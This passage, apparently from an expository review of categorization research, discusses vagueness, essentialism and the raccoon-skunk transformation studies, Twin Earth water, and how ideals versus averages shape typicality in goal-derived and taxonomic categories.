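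The account also predicts how sure people will be. If 70 per cent of the clues favour yes, there is a 33 per cent chance that at least six of a person's seven clues will favour yes, but only a 0.4 per cent chance that at least six will favour no. People who give the minority answer will therefore usually have mixed evidence and should feel less sure. Koriat and Sorka found that people were more confident and quicker when they gave the majority answer. When the question was repeated, people were also more confident and quicker when they gave the answer they themselves chose more often.

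These results suggest that many people in the minority do not have a firm opinion. But a shared pool of clues can't fully explain the disagreement. If everyone drew from the same pool, people would change their answers at least as often as they disagreed with each other, and in McCloskey and Glucksberg's experiment they changed them less often.

If people know when they are unsure, a "don't know" option should remove their least reliable judgments and make their answers more consistent from one occasion to the next. In 2012 Hampton and four colleagues found that it did so for questions of fact, but not for questions about category membership. People seem able to tell which facts they don't know, but not which of their classifications they will later change.

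### Is there a right answer?

Philosophers disagree about what these results mean for the bookend. Some think there is no fact about whether it is furniture. Supervaluation theory, which Kit Fine and Hans Kamp developed in the 1970s, makes this view precise. On this theory, a statement is true if it is true on every acceptable way of drawing the line around furniture, and false if it is false on every one. Some acceptable ways include bookends and others don't, so "A bookend is furniture" is neither true nor false. "A bookend is furniture or it isn't" is true, because it holds wherever we draw the line. This avoids the problem that fuzzy set theory had with the tomato that was half "a fruit and not a fruit".

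Hampton objects that the theory needs a definition of where the borderline region starts and ends, and those boundaries look just as vague as the original boundary. The theory also can't explain why a tomato seems more of a fruit than a pumpkin does without using the idea of similarity. Most people also don't treat borderline items as lacking an answer. When Hampton and colleagues let students choose between "not at all", "completely" and seven degrees in between, students used the degrees only 25 to 30 per cent of the time even for items of middling typicality.

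The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues instead that borderline cases have a right answer that nobody knows. On his view, there is an exact height at which a man becomes tall, and we don't know it, just as we don't know the exact average height of 30-year-old men. A 1999 study by Nicolao Bonini and colleagues provides some evidence that people treat the two cases alike. The lowest height that people would call tall was greater than the highest that they would call not tall, and they left the same kind of gap for "above average", which has an exact cutoff.

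Hampton thinks this is weak evidence, because the two judgments could produce similar gaps for different reasons. He also asks how the word "tall" could have become attached to one exact height that no speaker has ever known. The results with "don't know" answers count against Williamson's comparison too, since people's uncertainty about categories behaved differently from their uncertainty about facts. They don't refute him, because people could be ignorant of a fact without realising it. His view is most plausible for sharks and whales, where people do think there is an expert answer.

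A third possibility is that people can use a word in different but equally competent ways, so two people can disagree about whether chess is a sport without either being mistaken. Philosophers call this faultless disagreement. The two groups that Verheyen and Storms found for sports fit this view well, and so do the students who changed their criterion within a month. For furniture, the competent uses would differ mainly in how strict they are. A disagreement is harder to call faultless when the word is "lie" and one person is accusing the other of telling one.

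Hampton's explanation of how people learn words supports this third view. People mostly hear a word used for clear cases, so they seldom learn exactly where its boundary lies, and different speakers can draw it in different places without misusing the word.

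## Raccoons made to look like skunks: hidden nature against appearance

Some of Hampton's students who disagreed about whether a shark is a fish seem to have assumed that a fact about sharks settles the question, regardless of how sharks look. To test how far people rely on such facts, psychologists have told them stories in which one thing comes to look like another, then asked them what the first thing now is.

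### Doctors, raccoons and tires

The developmental psychologist Frank Keil published the best-known of these stories in 1989. In one, doctors make a raccoon look exactly like a skunk. JoVE, a publisher of filmed laboratory methods, has a version modelled on Keil's in which the doctors shave off some of the raccoon's fur, dye the rest black, bleach a white stripe down its back and put a sac of "super smelly stuff" into its body. The child sees a picture of the result and says whether it is a skunk or a raccoon. Other stories were about artifacts, or things people make, such as a tire that becomes a shoe.

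In JoVE's procedure, researchers score an answer 1 if the child says the thing has changed category, 2 if the child is unsure, and 3 if the child says it is still what it was. A higher average means more resistance to the change.

Keil's participants ranged from kindergarten to fourth grade, or roughly five to ten years old. The youngest usually said that the raccoon had become a skunk, and the oldest usually said that it was still a raccoon. Children of all ages accepted that the tire had become a shoe. Older children had therefore come to treat animals differently from artifacts, and were not just more reluctant to change what they called things.

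This result is weaker evidence against similarity models than it might seem. The doctors changed the raccoon's coat and smell but not its bones, blood, brain or parents, so it still shares most of its features with other raccoons. An older child who knows more about the insides of animals could compare it with raccoons and skunks on all those features and answer "raccoon". A harder test would have to change the animal's insides too.

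### An accident and a natural change

Lance Rips ran such a test in the same year, using two kinds of story. In one, toxic waste makes a bird-like creature look and act like an insect. The creature then mates with one of its original kind, and their offspring look like birds. In the other, bird-like creatures called sorps naturally mature into insect-like creatures called doons, whose offspring are sorps.

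Participants rated whether the creature was more typical of a bird or an insect, and which it was more likely to be. In the accident story they judged the altered creature, and in the other story they judged the young sorp. Hampton, Estes and Simmons (2007), in *Metamorphosis*, give Rips's averages on a scale from 1 (the creature's first category, here bird) to 10 (its later category, insect), with a midpoint of 5.5.

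| Creature | More typical of | More likely to be |
|---|---|---|
| After the accident | 7.1 | 4.5 |
| Young sorp | 3.2 | 5.8 |

People rated the altered creature much more typical of an insect than the young sorp was, but less likely to be an insect. No single scale of similarity can explain both ratings, because a creature that scored higher on it would be both more typical of an insect and more likely to be one. Hampton's threshold model therefore fails here unless people weight features differently in the two judgments, as he suggested they do for whales.

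As in the sorp result, people usually classify real immature animals by their adult form. They think of a tadpole as a young frog, rather than a frog as an old tadpole. Hampton and colleagues mention a mayfly that spends a year or more in the water as a nymph and less than five minutes as a flying adult, yet people still class the nymph as a mayfly.

Rips's results leave a role for similarity. If people had ignored appearance altogether, the altered creature's rating should have stayed near 1, but it rose to 4.5. The result also depends on what people take "similar" to mean. When the psychologist Robert Goldstone asked people which species the altered animal was more like, taking into account all the information they had, their similarity judgments no longer diverged from their category judgments. Rips therefore refuted the idea that people classify by the similarity they report when nobody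 tells them what to compare. A similarity theorist can still say that people compare animals' parents and offspring as well as visible features such as wings.

Critics think this reply concedes too much. *Respects for Similarity* reports that researchers who think concepts rest on theories complain that similarity is too flexible to explain anything. Hampton's threshold model had the same problem when its weights could vary. The reply also leaves open how people knew that offspring mattered more than wings.

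### A three-inch disc

Rips's other experiment used everyday objects instead of living things. He asked people for the size of the largest quarter and the smallest pizza they could think of, then described a round object with a diameter halfway between the two, such as three inches. People judged the object more similar to a quarter but more likely to be a pizza.

The models from the dot-pattern experiments get this wrong. Quarters are about one inch across. Suppose that the smallest pizza is five inches across and the usual pizza is 12, and that a person remembers ten quarters, one small pizza and nine usual ones. The three-inch disc differs in width by two inches from every quarter and from the small pizza, but by nine inches from the usual pizzas. With Nosofsky's similarity curve and a sensitivity of 1 per inch, the summed similarity is 1.35 for quarters and 0.14 for pizzas, so the exemplar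 model gives "pizza" a probability of only 9 per cent. The prototype model favours "quarter" even more strongly, since the disc is two inches from the typical quarter and nine from the typical pizza.

People presumably said "pizza" because pizzas vary in size and quarters don't. They could have applied that knowledge as a rule that no quarter is much wider than an inch, or by comparing the disc's distance from each category's average with the category's usual spread. If pizzas typically differ from their average by three inches and quarters by a hundredth of an inch, the disc is three typical differences from the average pizza and 200 from the average quarter. A learner who had stored only averages and spreads would therefore answer correctly without knowing why quarters are all the same size. The experiment shows that similarity to an average or to remembered cases is not enough to explain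 people's answers, but it does not show that people need a theory of coins.

It is also unclear how often people reason this way. Edward Smith and Steven Sloman repeated the experiment in 1994 and found that people's classifications differed from their similarity judgments only when they had to think aloud and the description was as bare as Rips's. When the description included other characteristic features, such as a quarter's silver colour, the classifications matched the similarity judgments.

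Two later experiments suggest that classification departs from similarity under more conditions than Smith and Sloman concluded. In *The Differential Effects of Causes on Categorization and Similarity*, the researchers told people how a category's attributes cause one another. This affected classification much more than similarity judgments, even though the descriptions were rich and nobody thought aloud. In *Dissociation between Categorization and Similarity Judgments*, people learned to sort unfamiliar shapes that had both necessary and characteristic features, and they sorted them by a necessary feature. People can therefore classify against similarity without much prompting if they have learned enough to tell which feature matters.

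### Explanations and essences

Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin proposed in 1985 that this knowledge is a kind of theory. On the theory view, a concept is part of a person's understanding of how the world works, and people put a thing in the category that best explains it. Their example is a party guest who jumps into a swimming pool fully dressed. People conclude that he is drunk, although few would list jumping into pools as a feature of drunk people, and he may not resemble any drunk person they remember. Doctors do something similar when they look for the disease that would explain a patient's symptoms.

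On this account, someone who meets an unfamiliar thing asks how it could have come about. For example, a baker could easily make a three-inch pizza, but no mint would issue a three-inch quarter. If a creature exposed to toxic waste looks like an insect but has chicks, it is probably a bird, because the waste would explain its appearance and an insect would be unlikely to have chicks. This account is weak because people often have no explanation to offer. Keil himself has pointed out that many well-educated people have only the most basic understanding of how the things around them work.

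In *Psychological essentialism*, Medin and Ortony (1989) introduced that term for the belief that a hidden nature makes a thing what it is and causes its visible features. The claim is about what people believe, so it could be true even if raccoons have no essence. People can also hold this belief without knowing what the essence is, in which case they have what Medin and Ortony call an essence placeholder. Many adults would fill it with DNA, but a child who has never heard of genes can still believe that something inside makes a raccoon a raccoon.

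People who fully believe that animals have essences think that an animal inherits its essence from its parents, passes it on to its offspring and can't lose it. They also think that all and only the members of a kind have its essence, so the kind has a sharp boundary. The essence therefore serves as a definition that nobody can state. These people treat an unfamiliar animal's appearance only as a clue to its kind. If appearance conflicts with evidence about the animal's parents, insides or offspring, they go by that evidence. If they have no such evidence, they expect a biologist to know what the animal is.

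In 1991, Susan Gelman and Henry Wellman found signs of this belief in young children. They described animals that had lost either their blood and bones or their fur and skin, and asked whether each was still the same kind of animal. The children's answers depended more on the insides. In a 1989 study by Michelle Barton and Lloyd Komatsu, people judged that a horse whose chromosomes had changed was no longer a horse, even if it still looked like one, and that any animal with a horse's chromosomes was a horse.

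### How much people differ

If people hold this belief firmly, they should say the altered bird is still a bird, so Rips's average of 4.5 is odd. The average could be near the middle because some people are sure it is a bird and others are sure it is not, as with the question of whether chess is a sport.

For three experiments, Hampton and colleagues wrote 16 stories in which an animal that "looked and acted just like" one species came to look and act like another, either through toxic contamination or through natural development. For example, a creature like a hummingbird ended up like a bee. In every story, the animal's offspring looked like the original animal.

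In the first experiment, 32 Princeton students rated both typicality and membership, as Rips's participants had, and the averages resembled his. Animals changed by an accident scored 8.5 for typicality of the new species but only 4.8 for membership in it. The membership average combined two groups of students. Twelve consistently moved the animal to its new category, and the other 20 consistently left it in the old one.

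People asked two questions about the same animal may assume that the experimenter wants two different answers, so in the second experiment each student answered only one kind of question. In the third, students chose a category before and after the change, and for half of them the story left out the offspring. The table shows how many students followed each pattern.

| Students' answers | Typicality and membership (32) | Membership only (32) | Before and after (46) | Before and after, no offspring (47) |
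|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always went by appearance and behaviour | 12 | 19 | 37 | 46 |
| Kept the original category after an accident | 17 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| No consistent pattern across the stories | 3 | 5 | 3 | 0 |

Hampton and colleagues expected the before-and-after questions to make students less willing to say that an animal had changed species, but the students who got those questions were more willing to say so. They could not explain why. These students also came from a different university and used a computer instead of paper, so the difference between the columns may not be due to the questions alone.

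Students also disagreed about animals that changed naturally. Among those in the first experiment who thought an accident made no difference, five classed both the young and the adult form by the adult form, as Rips had predicted. Nine classed both by the young form, which the offspring also looked like, and three gave the two forms different names, as we do with caterpillars and butterflies. Only seven of the 110 students who read the full stories and judged membership followed the pattern Rips thought typical.

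Omitting the offspring raised students' choice of the new category from 84 to 95 per cent and made them more confident in it. Most of those who had chosen the original species therefore seem to have taken the offspring as evidence that the animal's genes had not changed. Very few believed that an accident could never change an animal's kind.

Of the 12 students who went by appearance in the first experiment, ten sometimes mentioned deeper causes or the animal's offspring when they explained their answers. One thought that a giraffe-like animal had become a camel because giraffes' behaviour depends on their long necks. Hampton and colleagues suggest that such people believe in causal homeostasis, the idea that a bee is a bee because of a whole system of internal processes that keep it looking and acting like one. On this view, if the contamination has replaced that system, the animal is now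 a bee, even if its genes are still a hummingbird's. In the second experiment, though, nine of the 19 who went by appearance gave no other reason. The stories also said that the animal looked and acted just like the new species, which may have encouraged students to go by appearance.

These experiments limit what we can conclude from Rips's. Under some conditions, at least some people will say that a creature that looks exactly like an insect is a bird, but the averages do not describe how people in general think about animals.

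### Tea, salt water and penguins

Water is a good test of essentialism because most educated people know what its hidden nature is supposed to be. If people classify water by its hidden nature, they should call a liquid water when it is mostly H₂O. Malt (1994) tested this in the four experiments of *Water Is Not H2O*, with 159 undergraduates. On average, participants estimated that tea is 91 per cent H₂O and salt water only 83 per cent, so no cut-off percentage can include salt water as a kind of water and exclude tea. Malt's other results suggested that a liquid's use, location and source also influence whether people consider it water.

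Defenders of essentialism have replied to Malt. One reply is that people may believe tea is water with something added but call it "tea" because that tells the listener more. However, if names don't always reflect what people think a thing is, essentialists can't use names as evidence either. And someone who asks whether the liquid in a cup is water wants to know more than its chemistry.

If a category has an essence, it should also have a sharp boundary, so that an animal either is a bird or is not. Kalish (1992), in *A Re-examination of Graded Membership in Animal and Artifact Categories*, tested whether people treat membership this way. He first had 19 students rate an item's typicality and then, separately, its membership. The scale had a box at each end for "completely" or "not at all" a member, and seven degrees in between. For "female", about 80 per cent of the membership answers were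 in the end boxes. Answers about animals were reliably more graded. When students rated whether a penguin is a bird, 40 per cent of the answers used the degrees in between, compared with less than 10 per cent for a hummingbird.

Kalish accepted that some students might still have been rating typicality, so he asked 20 others to suppose that John says a strange animal is a lizard and Jane says it isn't. Must one of them be wrong, or is there room for disagreement? Very few students allowed disagreement about "square" or "even number", but 42 per cent did for "lizard" and 20 per cent for "dog". The samples are small, but they suggest that many people do not think a fact about the animal must settle such a disagreement.

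Students in a pilot study told Kalish that such disagreements could be acceptable because John and Jane might be using different criteria, such as how a bird looks, what it does or its biology. Each criterion might have a sharp boundary, and the disagreement would come from the choice between them. This is criterial vagueness again, in a category where essentialists would least expect it. In a 1995 article, Kalish reported that judgments of typicality and membership differed for transformed animals, as Rips had found. When he asked how typical the animals were "biologically speaking", the difference shrank or disappeared.

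### Causes without essences

The philosopher Michael Strevens argued in 2000 that psychologists had read too much into the transformation experiments. He thinks we can explain why older children say the dyed animal is still a raccoon by supposing only that they believe that something about being a raccoon causes raccoons to look and act as they do. The children need not also believe in a single hidden ingredient, or that this ingredient makes the animal a raccoon.

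Strevens's account explains Keil's results well. Dye and surgery explain why the animal looks like a skunk, so its appearance is no longer evidence that it is one. A child who knows only that raccoons normally turn out a certain way can work this out without any idea of an essence. Since Strevens's account assumes less than the essentialist one, it is preferable wherever both explain the same answers.

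Strevens's account has more trouble with answers that depend on one particular hidden property, as when people said that any animal with a horse's chromosomes is a horse. Strevens could reply that people learned about chromosomes at school and don't ordinarily use that knowledge to classify things. This is plausible for adults, but it doesn't apply to the children who thought that an animal's insides mattered more than its skin. Even these children might believe only that the insides cause most of the animal's features.

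An essentialist thinks an unfamiliar animal belongs to a definite kind, which the right test would reveal. Someone who believes only in causes will infer the kind that best explains what they see, but has no reason to expect a definite answer when the causes are mixed, as in an animal with a hummingbird's genes and a bee's body.

### Water in one sense

In 1975 the philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet with a liquid that looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst but is a different chemical. Most philosophers have said that the liquid is not water. In *Water is and is not H2O* (2020), Tobia, Newman and Knobe asked whether other people agree.

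Six hundred people recruited online each read a story about water, gold or tigers. In some stories the Twin Earth version looked familiar but had a different hidden nature, and in others both its appearance and its hidden nature were different. In the water stories, participants could answer that it was water, that it was not water, or that it was water in one sense but ultimately "not truly water at all" in another. The table shows the answers about familiar-looking versions from participants who passed two comprehension checks.

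| | Is a member | Is not a member | Is in one sense, is not in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 21% | 25% | 54% |
| Gold | 6% | 26% | 68% |
| Tiger | 21% | 37% | 42% |

Only about a quarter of people gave the philosophers' answer for water. When the liquid didn't look like water either, 81 per cent said it was not water, so people were not just choosing the most elaborate option.

Tobia and colleagues conclude that people have two separate criteria for such categories, one for appearance and use and the other for hidden nature. On their view, the liquid fully meets one criterion and fully fails the other, so it is not a borderline case. A bookend, by contrast, is only somewhat like furniture. Knobe and Newman had earlier found the same pattern of answers for words that carry a value, such as "artist".

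These results call for caution because a third of the participants failed a comprehension check, though the appearance of the liquid still made a difference when the researchers included them. People can also easily agree that there is "a sense in which" almost anything is true. In a second experiment, 182 people rated the two halves of the mixed answer separately on a scale from 1 to 7. When an item had the familiar appearance, the average rating was 4.73 for the claim that "there's a sense in which" it is a member of the category and 4.39 for the claim that it is not truly one. Both averages are only slightly above the midpoint of 4.

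The proposal does explain why people split when they have to give one answer, since they choose whichever criterion seems to fit the occasion. In an earlier draft, Tobia and colleagues report that people relied more on hidden nature in a scientific context. For example, a chemist who asks for a sample of water wants H₂O, but a mother who tells her child not to play in the water means the liquid in the ditch, whatever its chemical makeup. Stating a purpose rarely helped in the experiments of Hampton, Dubois and Yeh, but a scientific context may help more because most people already know which property of a liquid interests chemists.

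A hidden nature can therefore settle a new case only for people who believe there is one and agree on what it is. Older children believe that a raccoon has one and that dye doesn't change it, so they have little trouble classifying the dyed raccoon. Few people think a shoe has any nature beyond its shape and use, so a tire made into a shoe is simply a shoe. People disagree about the creature with a bee's body and a hummingbird's genes because some go by what it inherits and others by how its body works now. Hampton and colleagues imagine a tomato plant that engineers have modified to bear fruit just like grapes. Two people who had read a complete list of the plant's genes could still disagree about whether the fruit is a tomato.

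## Diet foods and trees: typicality set by ideals

A child, a dog and a photograph album belong together only as things to carry out of a burning house, since they don't look alike or share a hidden nature. In the early 1980s, Barsalou began studying ad hoc categories like this one, which people make up on the spot for a purpose. Some purposes come up so often that the category becomes familiar, as "foods to eat on a diet" does for someone who is always dieting. The term "goal-derived category" covers both kinds.

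People rate members of categories like diet foods as better or worse examples, as they do with birds and furniture, but they don't seem to base these ratings on similarity to the other members. A down jacket is an excellent example of clothes to wear in the snow because it is one of the warmest. Barsalou used the term "ideal" for the value that would best serve a category's goal, such as zero calories for diet foods.

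The ideal member of a category can be more extreme than any member a person has met. Suppose a dieter has eaten five diet foods with 15, 50, 60, 100 and 165 calories per 100 grams. Their average is 78, so a prototype model would rate a 78-calorie food as the best example. An exemplar model in which similarity falls to 0.37 at a difference of 40 calories would give a 60-calorie food almost twice the total similarity of a zero-calorie food. But the dieter's ideal is zero calories, so the dieter would rate the zero-calorie food as the best example.

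### Eighteen categories

In 1985 Barsalou published two experiments on what makes a member typical. The first used 18 categories. Nine were goal-derived, and nine were common taxonomic categories, such as clothing, whose members are broadly alike. Participants' ratings gave him five measures of each member:

- how good an example of the category it was
- its central tendency, meaning how similar it was to the other members
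- how well it met an ideal that he had chosen for the category, such as how necessary it is to wear a piece of clothing
- its frequency of instantiation, meaning how often it serves as a member of that category
- its familiarity, meaning how often people come across it in any setting

A chair is familiar to everyone, for example, but it seldom serves as something to burn for warmth.

Measures like these overlap. Dieters probably eat low-calorie foods more often than other foods, so calories might correlate with the goodness ratings only because frequency does. A partial correlation removes this overlap. To find the partial correlation between ideals and goodness, a researcher uses frequency to predict each of them, then correlates the parts that frequency failed to predict. If g is goodness, i is ideals and f is frequency, the formula is

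r(g, i without f) = (r(g, i) − r(g, f) × r(i, f)) / √((1 − r(g, f)²)(1 − r(i, f)²))

If ideals and frequency each correlate with goodness at 0.6 and with each other at 0.5, the partial correlation for ideals is 0.43. If ideals correlated with goodness at only 0.3, the partial correlation would be zero. Each of Barsalou's figures is a partial correlation that controls for two other measures in the table.

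| Measure | Goal-derived categories | Taxonomic categories |
|---|---|---|
| Central tendency | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| Ideals | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Frequency of instantiation | 0.51 | 0.36 |

Squaring a partial correlation gives the share of the variation left unexplained by the other measures that a given measure explains. Central tendency explains half of this remaining variation in typicality for taxonomic categories, which fits Rosch and Mervis's results on family resemblance, but almost none for goal-derived categories. Ideals explain about a fifth for both, so even in categories like furniture and clothing, typicality doesn't depend only on closeness to the average.

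The result for frequency is harder to interpret. People may think something is a good birthday present because they have often seen it given, or they may often give it because it makes a good present.

### Teachers who jog

Barsalou's second experiment manipulated the determinants of typicality instead of measuring them. Rein, Goldwater and Markman describe the method in *What is typical about the typicality effect in category-based induction?* and repeat it with 65 students at the University of Texas.

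Participants learned to distinguish two groups of teachers by their spare-time activities. Everyone in one group jogged and everyone in the other read the newspaper, whether daily, weekly or monthly. Each group also had three other common activities, such as playing chess or renovating houses, and each teacher did one, two or three of them. For some participants, the groups taught physical education and current events, while for others the same groups taught two programming languages.

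In Barsalou's data, participants who had learned about physical education teachers rated daily joggers as better examples than monthly joggers, and the number of common activities had little or no effect. Participants who thought the same people taught programming rated them by the number of common activities and ignored how often each person jogged. In Rein and colleagues' version, common activities had some effect in both conditions, but a much smaller one when jogging was relevant to the job.

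The two groups of participants had studied identical examples, so the difference between them was what they already knew about the job. Someone who has never met a physical education teacher can still work out that one ought to be fit. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an ideal can come from knowing a category's purpose. It also shows that a category doesn't have a fixed kind of typicality, because changing the label changed which kind applied.

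### A direction instead of a centre

Voorspoels, Vanpaemel and Storms (2010), in *Ideal representations in a similarity space*, turned the notion of an ideal into a formal model and tested it against the exemplar and prototype models. Instead of a stored point or points, their model has a direction in the space of features. The further an item lies in that direction, the more typical it is:

T(i) = (xᵢ₁v₁ + xᵢ₂v₂ + …) / √(v₁² + v₂² + …)

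The x's are the item's coordinates and the v's give the direction. If the direction is (3, 4), an item at (3, 4) scores 5 and an item at (6, 8) scores 10, even if no known member lies that far out. An exemplar model's score would fall as the item moved away from the stored members.

The researchers fitted the three models to typicality ratings for 11 taxonomic categories, such as birds and tools, and 10 ad hoc categories, such as wedding gifts and things to take to the beach. They built the spaces for the taxonomic categories from people's similarity judgments, and those for the ad hoc categories from how people sorted the members into piles. They scored each model by its average fit over all its possible settings, so that flexibility alone would not improve its score.

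For a few categories, the best model depended on how many dimensions the space had. Of the nine taxonomic categories where one model was consistently best, the exemplar model was best for eight and the ideal model for birds. Of the nine such ad hoc categories, the ideal model was best for seven, and the exemplar model was best for hunting weapons and, narrowly, for things used to bake an apple pie. The prototype model was rarely competitive.

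The ideal model fit the ratings best for ways to get from Brussels to London, but it still didn't predict them very well. A likely reason is that people use more than one criterion to judge this category, a form of vagueness that Verheyen and colleagues studied in the same category and called criterial. A model with a single direction can't represent two criteria.

This comparison agrees with Barsalou's results but leaves open how people find the direction. The researchers adjusted the direction until it fitted the typicality ratings, so the model's only information about what people want from a wedding gift came from those ratings.

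### Oaks, maples and weeds

"Tree" looks like a plain taxonomic category, so we would expect an average tree to be the best example. Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000), in *Tall is typical*, tested this with 24 tree experts from the Chicago area (five taxonomists, nine landscapers and ten park maintenance workers) and 20 undergraduates who didn't work with trees. Both groups rated how good an example of a tree each of 48 species was, using Rosch and Mervis's instructions.

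The researchers compared the ratings with several measures. They calculated central tendency from an earlier task in which the experts had sorted the species into groups. They measured weediness by counting how many times experts in that task had put a species in a group of "weed trees". Weed trees drop branches because their wood is weak, make a mess or grow where nobody wants them. The researchers took the heights from field guides.

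| Species | Height (feet) | Weed score | Experts' rank | Novices' rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White oak | 65 | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Sugar maple | 68 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Little-leaf linden | 85 | 0 | 22 | 46 |
| Eastern cottonwood | 88 | 11 | 29 | 32 |
| Box elder | 40 | 13 | 45 | 35 |
| Amur maple | 17 | 0 | 46 | 1 |
| Grey dogwood | 13 | 0 | 48 | 34 |

For the experts, the partial correlations with goodness of example were −0.59 for weediness, 0.54 for height and 0.35 for central tendency. Lynch and colleagues describe these figures as percentages of variance, but they are correlations, and their squares are about 35, 29 and 12 per cent. Together, the three predictors explained 69 per cent of the variation in the experts' ratings. Central tendency added little, since height and weediness alone explained 65 per cent.

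The claim that the best trees are of "extraordinary height" is overstated. The experts' five best examples average about 65 feet, compared with 51 feet for the whole list, and the linden, the tallest tree that nobody called a weed, ranked only 22nd. Lynch and colleagues also added height to their list of predictors after looking at the results. Still, taller species tended to be rated as better examples over the whole range of heights, which wouldn't happen if people preferred trees of average height.

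Ideals differed somewhat by job. Height and weediness both predicted the typicality ratings of taxonomists and landscapers. Maintenance workers' ratings depended mainly on weediness, which causes them trouble, and to a lesser extent on central tendency.

People who look after trees would understandably rate weedy trees as poor examples, but no goal obviously explains why they rate taller trees as better ones. Shade is a possibility, although the experts rarely mentioned it. Lynch and colleagues suggest that height matters because it separates trees from shrubs and other plants.

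The novices' ratings depended almost entirely on how familiar they were with a species, with a partial correlation of 0.88. The Amur maple was an exception, since the novices ranked it first although few had heard of it. The experts ranked it 46th. The novices were rating names, and they probably assumed that anything called a maple was like the maples they knew. We can therefore infer little from their ratings about how people who can't name trees would rate the trees themselves. The study also had no direct measure of which trees the novices thought were alike, so it used scientific classification instead.

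### The wild turkey

The anthropologist Scott Atran had already found something similar with birds. He showed 104 pictures of Central American birds to Itzaj Maya people in the Petén region of Guatemala and to students at the University of Michigan, and asked which were the "true" birds. Both groups also sorted the birds by similarity, and in both sortings small perching birds such as sparrows were most like the other birds. The students chose these as true birds, but the Itzaj chose the wild turkey and its relatives, explaining that the turkey is extremely beautiful and its meat is tasty.

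The Itzaj agreed with the students about which birds were most central, so they had evidently noticed which features birds share, but they didn't use those features to decide what a true bird is. Rosch and Mervis had taken typicality to reflect how attributes cluster in the environment, and that may have been true for the students. But for the students, the same birds fit both the average and the ideal, so nobody could tell from their judgments alone which one they were using.

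### Good example or typical example?

Kim and Murphy disputed the view that ideals determine typicality. They reported in 2011 that adults regarded average members as representative, even in goal-based categories, and found no evidence that adults saw ideal members that way.

Some of the conflict may come from wording, because asking how good an example something is invites people to think about how good the thing is, while asking how typical it is doesn't. Kittur, Holyoak and Hummel (2006) argue in *Ideals Aren't Always Typical* that the two judgments can differ. Barsalou and Lynch's group both asked about goodness of example, as Rosch had, while the Itzaj answered a third question, about "true" birds. Psychologists who treat these questions as interchangeable are probably right about robins, for which the answers coincide, but wrong about diet foods.

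### Which members people generalize from

Average members of a category seem to be more useful than ideal ones for making predictions. In a 1990 experiment, more than 90 per cent of people thought that a fact about robins' blood was better evidence about all birds than the same fact about penguins. Psychologists called this a typicality effect, but robins are both typical and average, so either property could have caused it.

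In their first experiment, Rein and colleagues separated the two with 24 categories. Half were ordinary artifacts, such as chairs and bicycles, and half were defined by the role something plays, such as pet, job and predator. Role categories include many goal-derived ones. For each category, the researchers described one ideal member and one average member, using the attributes that other people had listed most often. The ideal predator, for example, was smart, strong, agile, cunning and camouflaged. On an 11-point scale, 46 students rated how good an example each member was. They also estimated what percentage of the category would share an unnamed "property X" that the member had.

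| Categories | Good example: average member | Good example: ideal member | Generalization: average member | Generalization: ideal member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artifacts | 7.6 | 6.3 | 6.7 | 5.2 |
| Roles | 6.6 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 5.2 |

People generalized more from the average member in both kinds of category. Ratings and generalization differed most clearly for jobs. Students rated the ideal job a much better example than the average job (6.8 to 5.1), but they generalized much more from the average job (6.1 to 4.4).

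Across all the role categories, ideal members were better examples than average members by only 0.3 points, and in four of the 12 categories (drug, game, gift and home) the average member was the better example. The experiment with the teachers is stronger evidence because the researchers varied the two influences independently. When students thought they were looking at physical education teachers, how often someone jogged affected how good an example they considered that person to be. It had no reliable effect on how many other teachers they expected to share an unknown activity, which they judged by the number of common activities.

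This makes sense because an average member is similar to more of the others, so what is true of it is more likely to be true of them. People know that a perfect job is unusual.

When a property is unnamed, people can reason only from similarity. When tree experts are told that two trees have different diseases and asked which disease all trees are likely to have, they consider how susceptible each species is and which trees grow near it, according to Rein and colleagues. They don't rely on ideals or averages. The Itzaj reason similarly about bird diseases.

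### Normal amounts of television

Averages and ideals can also combine in one judgment. Bear and Knobe, in *Normality*, asked 92 people about 20 quantities, such as the hours of television a person watches in a day. One group estimated the average amount, another the ideal amount, and a third the normal amount. People thought the average was four hours a day but a normal amount was about three.

For 14 of the 20 quantities, the normal amount fell between the average and the ideal, compared with about a third expected by chance. When Bear and Knobe predicted the logarithm of the normal amount from the logarithms of the other two, the weights were 0.70 for the average and 0.33 for the ideal. By these weights, doubling people's estimate of the average would raise the normal amount by about 62 per cent, and doubling their ideal would raise it by about 26 per cent.

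The average alone explained 93 per cent of the variation in normal amounts, and adding the ideal raised this to 96 per cent. The increase looks small because the quantities ranged from hours to calories, so even a rough estimate of size would predict most of the variation. A more serious limitation is that Bear and Knobe chose quantities for which they expected the average and the ideal to differ. Where the two are similar, a blend of them could not be detected, as with American students and songbirds.

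They found the same double influence on how people use adjectives such as "large" and on which members of a category people judge to be prototypical. In the last study, people learning about a new category combined what they were told was common with what they were told was good. In *The Average Isn't Normal*, Knobe (2022) concludes that people ordinarily think in terms of a notion of normal that already includes a value judgment, so the notion that needs explaining is the purely statistical average, which scientists use all the time.

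### What the examples leave out

A learner who sees only a category's members can work out their average but may not be able to work out the ideal. Someone who knew the calories in the dieter's five foods, but nothing about diets, could calculate the average of 78 but couldn't tell whether a better example would have fewer calories or more. Someone might have packed the same five foods for a polar trek, where more calories would be better.

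Levering and Kurtz (2007), in *Learning-Based Constraints on Graded Structure in Category Representations*, used pictures of cylinders that varied in height and radius to test what people learn from examples. People who only studied the ten members of a category later rated the average cylinder most typical. Others learned to tell the same ten cylinders from ten members of a second category, and rated the cylinder furthest from that second category most typical. A third group saw how well each cylinder performed a task, and rated the best performers most typical.

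Learners can therefore find an ideal without knowing any goal, as long as they also see things outside the category. A person who saw the five diet foods next to cheesecake and fried chicken could work out that fewer calories are better. This may be how height became an ideal for trees. But comparing two categories reveals only the features on which they differ. Comparing trees with shrubs would teach someone that trees are tall, but not that it is bad for a tree to drop branches on parked cars.

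People who know a category's goal can work out its ideal directly, and Barsalou thought they often do this while planning, before they have encountered any members. Someone starting a first diet knows that fewer calories are better before choosing any foods. By contrast, the students in the tree study had seen trees all their lives but had never had to look after any, and a species' weediness had no reliable effect on how they rated it.

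## Predicting beyond the trained range: line lengths and rules

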